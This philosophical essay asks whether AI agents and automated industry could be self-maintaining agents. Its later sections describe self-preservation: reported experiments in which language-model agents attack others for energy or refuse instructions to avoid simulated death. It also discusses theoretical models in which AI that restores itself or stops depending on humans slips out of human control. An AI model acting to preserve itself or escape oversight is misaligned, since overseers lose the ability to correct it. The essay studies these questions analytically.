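An AI company may already contain a small closed set of constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense. The current model's weights constrain the writing of the training program, which constrains the last step in making new weights, and neither process uses up its constraint. Weights and code therefore help to produce each other over several generations of models.

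As with Hintze's small models, the old weights produce a successor and don't renew themselves. Drawing a larger boundary, so that the company is the system, has the advantage that replacing one model with the next can count as maintenance, much as a body replaces its blood cells.

The figures for code cover Anthropic's whole codebase, so we can't tell from them how much of the training program the models wrote. The pair fails Brown and Vittadello's test of whether one process would stop without the other, because Anthropic's engineers trained its early models while writing nearly all the code themselves and could presumably do so again, though far more slowly. The pair would pass only if the engineers left or could no longer do the work.

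Even a company that automated all of its research would still buy its processors and electricity. Anthropic says chip manufacturing and the expansion of power grids might limit progress more than the models' intelligence does.

### What would machines still have to take over?

At least five kinds of physical work would remain:

| Work | What it provides | Some of what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | Processors and memory | Precision optics, very pure silicon and gases, steady power |
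| Mining and refining | Copper, silicon, steel and other materials | Vehicles, furnaces, power, control chips |
| Power supply | Electricity, cables and transformers | Copper, steel, control chips |
| Construction | Factories, data centres and cooling | Cement, steel, cranes, power |
| Repair | Working machines in all of the above | Spare parts, and hands or robots to fit them |

Many entries in the table's last column refer back to its rows. For example, chip factories need power, and power stations need chips. Industry therefore already contains many of the loops of dependence that closure requires, but most of them need people to complete them. If robots did all the work, the loops would close without people.

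#### The factory on the Moon

In 1980, a NASA summer study worked out how such a system might operate. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that a rocket would deliver to the Moon. Using solar power, robots would dig up lunar soil, refine it, make parts from it and use them to expand the factory. The seed was supposed to produce its own mass in about a year.

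The study's engineers also used the word "closure", but for something they could measure. Roughly, it is the share of its own parts that the factory can make:

closure = mass of parts made inside ÷ mass of all parts needed

This number has to be read with care, because the factory must make not only every kind of part but also enough of each, and fast enough. Engineers call the parts that have to come from outside "vitamins", because a factory, like a body, may need only a little of them but can't do without them. Computer chips are an example, since they are light and very hard to make.

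Suppose the factory has 96% closure, so each 100-ton copy needs 4 tons of imported parts. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the number of factories doubles every year, one factory will become 1,024 after ten years, and the 1,023 copies will have required 4,092 tons of imported parts. The imported share of each copy stays at 4%, but the tonnage imported each year doubles along with the number of factories.

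If the imports stop, the factories can't make any more complete copies, and the existing ones start to run down. Suppose each factory has 1,000 control chips and 200 spares, and 100 chips fail every year. The spares run out after two years. The chips may weigh only a few kilograms, so a factory could have 99.99% closure by mass and still fail for lack of them. Like the money in the invented agent's wallet, the spares delay the dependence but don't remove it.

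The last 4% is also harder to close than the first 96% because the machines that make the missing parts need parts too. Say we add a 50-ton chip workshop that can make 3 of the 4 missing tons but contains 10 tons of lenses, pumps and chemicals that the factory can't make. The enlarged factory weighs 150 tons and has to import 11 of them, so its closure falls from 96% to about 93%. To reach 100%, one has to keep adding workshops until together they can make everything they need, and by then the system might be more like a country than a factory.

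Taken strictly, though, Rosen's definition excludes people as well as the 96% factory. Many real vitamins become coenzymes, which assist a reaction and can be reused, so they are constraints that people get from plants and microbes. If we still count people as closed, we probably have to allow a factory some imported parts.

### How close is automated industry?

Data centres are a good place to look, because agents run in them and they already contain robots. Robot arms have fetched tape cartridges in large storage libraries since the 1980s. The job is easy for a robot because the cartridges all have the same shape and sit in known positions. Technicians still do most repairs, such as tracing a bad cable or replacing a leaking pump.

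The system could also be built to need fewer repairs. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands for two years. The company reported that they failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. So an agent could run for a long time in a data centre that nobody enters. But the servers that failed stayed broken, and durable equipment, like a large stock of spares, only delays the need for replacements from outside.

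Even a data centre with excellent repair robots would still assemble parts made elsewhere. The robots would replace the technicians listed in the invented agent's table, but not the chip factory, the mine or the people who make robots.

Recent theoretical work focuses more on what would happen if people were no longer needed. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), AI would stop depending on humans if it could do all the work they do and robots closed the supply chain. In one path illustrated with the paper's bargaining model, the AI's bargaining power grows until people no longer benefit from trading with an AI that doesn't care about them. This happens before the AI's independence reaches a critical level. From then on, the AI has to care about people more and more for the arrangement to remain good for them.

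*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which shocks knock out AI systems and people can choose to restore the ones that are aligned with them. This favours aligned systems, but only while AI depends on people to restore it. If AI's ability to restore itself exceeds a threshold, alignment no longer persists, even if people always choose correctly. The threshold is lower when shocks are rare or alignment is costly.

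An AI doesn't need a chip factory to restore a copy from a backup. It might therefore pass this threshold long before industry could supply itself, while people were still making plenty of servers and spares. So partial self-maintenance may matter more for human control than closure does.

### Would full self-supply be enough?

Suppose machines eventually mine the ore, generate the power, make the chips, build and repair the factories, and train the models that run them. People contributed only the original machines, which have all since worn out.

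I think this industry would meet the definition of closure. It would pass Montévil and Mossio's test, since its constraints would produce one another. It would also pass Rosen's, because only materials and sunlight would come from outside. A strict reader could object while even one human-made machine was still helping to make parts, but the objection would no longer apply once the industry had built that machine's replacement. The industry would also regenerate its own constraints, as López-Díaz and Gershenson require.

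An industry that supplied itself would also address objections besides the one about human-made hardware. Files can last for years without upkeep, but furnaces crack and bearings wear out, so the industry would be precarious in much the way an organism is, and it would decay if someone paused it. Its closure would not exist only in software, because most of the parts that made one another would be physical machines. Mossio and Bich doubt that closure extends beyond biology because it requires complex chemistry, but refining metals and making chips involve a great deal of complex chemistry.

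At least at first, one of Rubin and colleagues' objections would still apply, because people could choose the industry's objectives, for example by having it make cars for them. That wouldn't stop the industry from maintaining itself, just as breeding dogs for human purposes doesn't stop dogs from maintaining themselves. The cars would contribute nothing to the industry's upkeep, but its mines and chip factories would, so they would have functions in Mossio and colleagues' sense, whatever their designers had wanted.

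But the closed system would be the industry rather than the agent. If the agent consists of a model, a scaffold and some notes, something else would still make its processors, so it would still score zero on the part-by-part test. One could reply that the agent's functional boundary should now include the whole industry, since we could fairly call the factories its body if a single agent ran everything.

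That reply is less convincing when many agents share the same machines, as the 30,000 at Anthropic did in August. The whole industry can't be each agent's separate body. The agents would all be parts of it, like cells in an animal, except that each cell makes its own proteins and no agent would make its own processors.

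## If an agent is not closed, can it still be an agent?

Philosophers use "agent" more strictly than AI developers do, to mean something that acts rather than merely moves or reacts. A system might be an agent in this sense even if other things make its parts, because it can act capably (interactive autonomy) without producing itself (constitutive autonomy). Some theorists disagree because they think a system can have its own goals only if it has to keep itself going.

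### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give a detailed version of this view. They start from a loose description that fits most definitions: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turn this into three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so no observer has to decide where it ends. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.
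- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its interaction with the environment, at least some of the time.
- **Normativity.** The interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism makes its membrane and other parts. These parts need fuel to keep working, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poisons are bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It also controls its own movement. As the sugar concentration around it changes, it alters how often the filaments that propel it reverse their rotation, which tends to carry it towards more sugar.

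Other cases meet only some of the conditions:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves its own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell exchanging water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

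The second condition is difficult to define. An agent doesn't always supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can one always identify an action from the physics, because a diver and someone who slips off the same cliff fall in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask only that the agent sometimes changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

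- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The third adds that, during some period T, the agent itself changes some of the conditions. The diver does this by jumping, and then falls because of gravity.

Under the full definition, which combines the three conditions, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. The definition therefore requires precariousness and a kind of closure, but the processes don't have to be chemical. Being alive is enough for agency in the right circumstances, but it isn't necessary.

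The invented agent from earlier comes close to meeting this definition. Its working, earning, paying and hosting depend on one another, and all of them would stop once its savings ran out. If it lowers its prices when its balance falls, it adjusts its dealings with clients in a way that keeps the cycle going. But according to a footnote, the adjustment must come from the system as a whole, not from a subsystem acting as a central controller. The model does nearly all the regulating in the invented agent, and the rest of the agent neither made nor changes the model's weights. An animal's brain also does a lot of regulating, but the animal's body grows and maintains it.

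López-Díaz and Gershenson consider accounts like the 2009 definition too permissive, because flames and thermostats can also persist or return to a preferred state. This seems a little unfair to that definition, since a thermostat's parts don't sustain one another and a flame doesn't change its behaviour to avoid going out. López-Díaz and Gershenson also require an agent to anticipate, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour in light of possible futures. Language-model agents can plan ahead, but they would have more trouble meeting the requirement that this ability arise from an organization that regenerates itself.

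Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, are stricter. They hold that only cells can have minimal agency, which excludes viruses, and that a machine's apparent agency belongs to the people who made it. One reason they give is that organisms depend on the particular materials they are made of, while software can run on different hardware. They also ask whether the AI or its creator would judge if the AI's actions had succeeded. This second argument is more useful because it doesn't depend on the claim that materials matter.

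### Do language models meet the conditions?

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They conclude that these systems fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

They find it hard even to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which could equally run other software, but none of these produces itself.

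As for norms, nothing in the model decays if it answers badly. Developers chose the loss function, the measure of error used to train it. Its answers often look purposeful because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output "purpose-structured" to distinguish it from behaviour that has a purpose for the system itself.

They are less firm about asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, which then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to its next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, and agent software builds on this by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents. They concede that these additions make the model more of a source of its own interactions, and that models can then partly escape their reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape they roll through".

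They also compare a language model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. In their account, he uses the notes to regain the agency he lost. This suggests that notes can matter a lot to agency, at least for someone who already has a living body and purposes of his own.

#### Which claims no longer fit?

Some of their supporting claims describe a chatbot better than the agents of 2026. For example, they say that the system has no memory and keeps no trace of what it processes except the output it feeds back to itself. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) also describes language models as stateless when they run. That is true of the model alone, but not of an agent that keeps notes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including paused tasks that can resume, memories of past events,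 stored skills, and permissions that outlast the original interaction. An agent can have some of these without the others.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that one classical type of AI agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consults them together whenever it acts. A language-model agent, by contrast, can break a promise recorded in a file because its scaffold didn't load that file.

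The claim that a prompt fully drives the system has also become less accurate. The OpenLife agents could eventually set the timers that woke them and rewrite the files they read on waking. The model still needs a prompt each time, but calling such an agent purely reactive overlooks its role in determining when it runs and what it reads.

A third claim is that models never detect their own mistakes unless someone prompts them. But an agent that runs its own code gets the error message and can try again without being asked. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask separately whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own, and they answer no to both for language models. The first answer is too strong for agents that test their work, although ELITE's collapse without its fixed scripts suggests that these agents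 still rely on outside checks. The second is harder to dispute, because people chose what the models were trained to do well.

The conclusion that today's AI agents lack agency still holds, but it has less support because they meet much of the asymmetry condition. It now depends on the individuality and normativity conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros say that new forms of digital agency may yet appear. They also suggest that the lack of agency could be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt.

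### Can a habit sustain itself?

People follow many norms that have little to do with staying alive. A philosopher, for example, may struggle over a sentence because she wants to be a good philosopher. Enactive theorists often explain such norms through habits. This suggests a middle position, in which a pattern of behaviour might maintain itself, and so have norms, without a metabolism. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* quotes a description of habits as self-sustaining networks of bodily, neural and interactional processes. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* compares the role of habits in behaviour to that of cells in biology.

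Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulated robot that works this way. As it moves, it records what its sensors and motors are doing and how they are changing. When it gets into a similar state again, nearby records push it to do what it did before. Each record has a weight w, which changes over time:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

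Here d is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and close to 0 when it is far from that state. The record's weight falls by 1 per unit of time while the robot is far away and rises by 9 while it is exactly in that state, so the weight holds steady if the robot spends about a tenth of its time there. A record's influence also depends on its weight, and a new record that the robot doesn't revisit for 1,000 units of time loses about 85% of its influence.

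In one experiment, a separate program steered the robot towards a light for 100 units of time. The robot then took control and kept approaching the light long after the original records would have faded without use. In another, the researchers gave the robot 5,000 random records and no training. It settled into a few repeated patterns, such as moving around the light in a square with rounded corners.

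Egbert and Barandiaran stress that the habit is more than the stored records. If something prevents the robot from acting out the habit, the records fade and the habit disappears. They leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether agency requires a network of habits.

The model shows that a pattern can be precarious and self-sustaining without metabolism. But the records fade only because the program subtracts 1 from their weights, and the habit maintains neither the program nor the robot. Most human habits don't make brain cells either, though some, such as eating regularly, help keep those cells alive.

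The agent might also be a larger system. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups, and people combined with machines, can meet the three conditions even though the combined system isn't alive, because some of its components are. On this view, a person and an AI agent working closely together might form one agent, with the person supplying the norms. Tomczyk leaves entirely artificial systems for separate treatment.

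### Could an identity file become a habit?

The rules that agents write in their own policies and identity files resemble habits, but they are stored instructions. Suppose the invented agent writes "send clients short messages" in its identity file and follows that rule from then on. The agent wrote the rule, and the rule shapes its behaviour. But following it every day wouldn't make it any stronger, and it would still be in the file after a year in which the agent sent only long messages.

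A different memory system could make the agent's policies more like habits. For example, the agent could delete its policies every Sunday and write new ones based on what it did that week. If it sent short messages, it would write a rule in favour of short messages, which would lead it to send more of them. The rule would last only because the agent kept acting on it. One could test this by making the agent send long messages for a week. If the rule disappears on Sunday and doesn't return, the behaviour was sustaining it.

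The weights complicate this test because a model may favour short messages as a result of its training, in which case the rule will come back whatever the agent has done before. One could check this by giving two copies of the same model different habits and then the same work. If they stayed different for months, their own histories would be sustaining the difference. OpenLife can't settle this because its agents used several different models.

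Even a habit that passed this test wouldn't settle whether the agent is an individual. Agents receive their identity files, their notes and messages from strangers all as text. *Agent Identity Evals* points out that this makes it hard to separate the description of an agent from its environment. If a stranger's email can change the agent's behavior as easily as its identity file can, the file does little to distinguish the agent from its surroundings. A habit that resisted such changes would be better evidence of individuality, particularly if the agent noticed and corrected its own departures from the habit.

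### Accounts that don't require closure

Other philosophers don't think an agent has to maintain itself. Functionalists define mental states by how they arise from inputs, affect other states and lead to behaviour. Representational versions of functionalism add that a mind reasons with internal models of the world. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models do well by this standard. Someone who reads that it will rain may decide to take an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference and, though it has no body to pick up the umbrella, can tell someone else to take it.

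The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". As Barandiaran and Almendros present his view, an agent must be able to perform certain actions independently of outside control. They object that this would count too many things as agents, because it doesn't distinguish actions from other events. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown into one by the wind isn't. This example doesn't seem to refute Floridi, since someone being blown by the wind isn't moving independently. A Parkinson's tremor is a harder case for him, because the movement comes from inside the person and still isn't something they do. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse his phrase and describe language models as collective intelligence without agency.

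According to Tomczyk, Daniel Dennett holds that observers attribute autonomy to a system to explain and predict its behaviour, and that asking whether the autonomy is authentic is pointless. This approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, does not depend on what is inside the system. If we can best predict the invented agent's behaviour by assuming that it wants to pay its rent, we may treat it as an agent with that desire.

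Some accounts that don't require closure are stricter. Donald Davidson required an agent to have beliefs, desires and intentions, which he thought depended on language and on concepts of truth and falsity. He concluded that only humans qualify. By this standard the bacterium isn't an agent, but a language model's status is debatable because it uses language.

Accounts based on self-maintenance explain better than rival accounts why sugar matters to a bacterium even if nobody is watching, and why a tremor isn't an action. They also give a reason for drawing an agent's boundary in one place and not another. They have more difficulty than the others with people who knowingly sacrifice themselves, and must treat such people as maintaining an identity other than their biological one.

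The accounts that don't require closure can easily explain self-sacrifice, since they count anything that guides behaviour as a goal. They are also more useful for predicting what an AI agent will do, because someone can learn its goals without knowing who made its processor. But they are less helpful for deciding whether those goals are the agent's own. For example, a chess program pursues checkmate very effectively, even though losing has no effect on it.

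### Do agents try to stay alive?

Self-preservation might seem the best evidence that an agent has norms of its own. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested for it in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a computer model of creatures that gather food on a grid. Their agents ran on language models from 2024 and 2025. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The agents' instructions included these rules but no goal of surviving.

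In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Either could kill the other and take its energy, or share its own. These are some of the results, with and without an extra sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Shared | Shared, with the "game" sentence |
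|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, even GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one could be due to chance. By a standard exact test, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

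In another test, agents had to fetch treasure from the north. All but one of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the only way led through poison, and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon kill them, GPT-4o and three smaller models complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. An agent that expects to die on the way may also expect to fail at the task, so refusing to cross isn't clear evidence of a survival instinct.

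Masumori and Ikegami call their results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but elsewhere they say it is unclear whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching. Their own explanation is closer to pattern matching. Human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and models learn it by predicting text. The instructions also told the agents that they could "die" and "kill", which would remind a human reader of such writing too. The researchers tried softer words for attacking and got similar results, but they don't report removing the statement that an agent without energy dies.

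They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its usual aggression reflected a real survival instinct. But the rules and consequences were the same in both versions, so the behaviour may equally have depended on the description. People also behave differently in games, so this doesn't prove that the models had no goals of their own. It does suggest a difference from a bacterium, whose need for sugar stays the same however anyone describes its situation.

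The differences between models are more informative, because all the agents faced the same threat, yet GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. Training seems the most likely source of these differences. Animals also inherit different responses to the same danger, but they get them from ancestors that survived, whereas developers selected the models' weights for predicting text and giving useful answers. When a simulated agent died, the program removed a character from a grid, but the model playing it was unharmed.

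A better experiment would vary the language about survival separately from the actual threat to the agent. One version could keep the same rules but call energy "points" and death "the end of your turn". Another could let the lease on an agent's server run out, with no mention of survival in the agent's instructions or files, and test whether the agent noticed and paid. If agents protected themselves only when the text mentioned death, they would probably be repeating patterns from human writing. Paying the rent without such a prompt would be better evidence that they had a norm of their own, provided they didn't need the server to finish a job.
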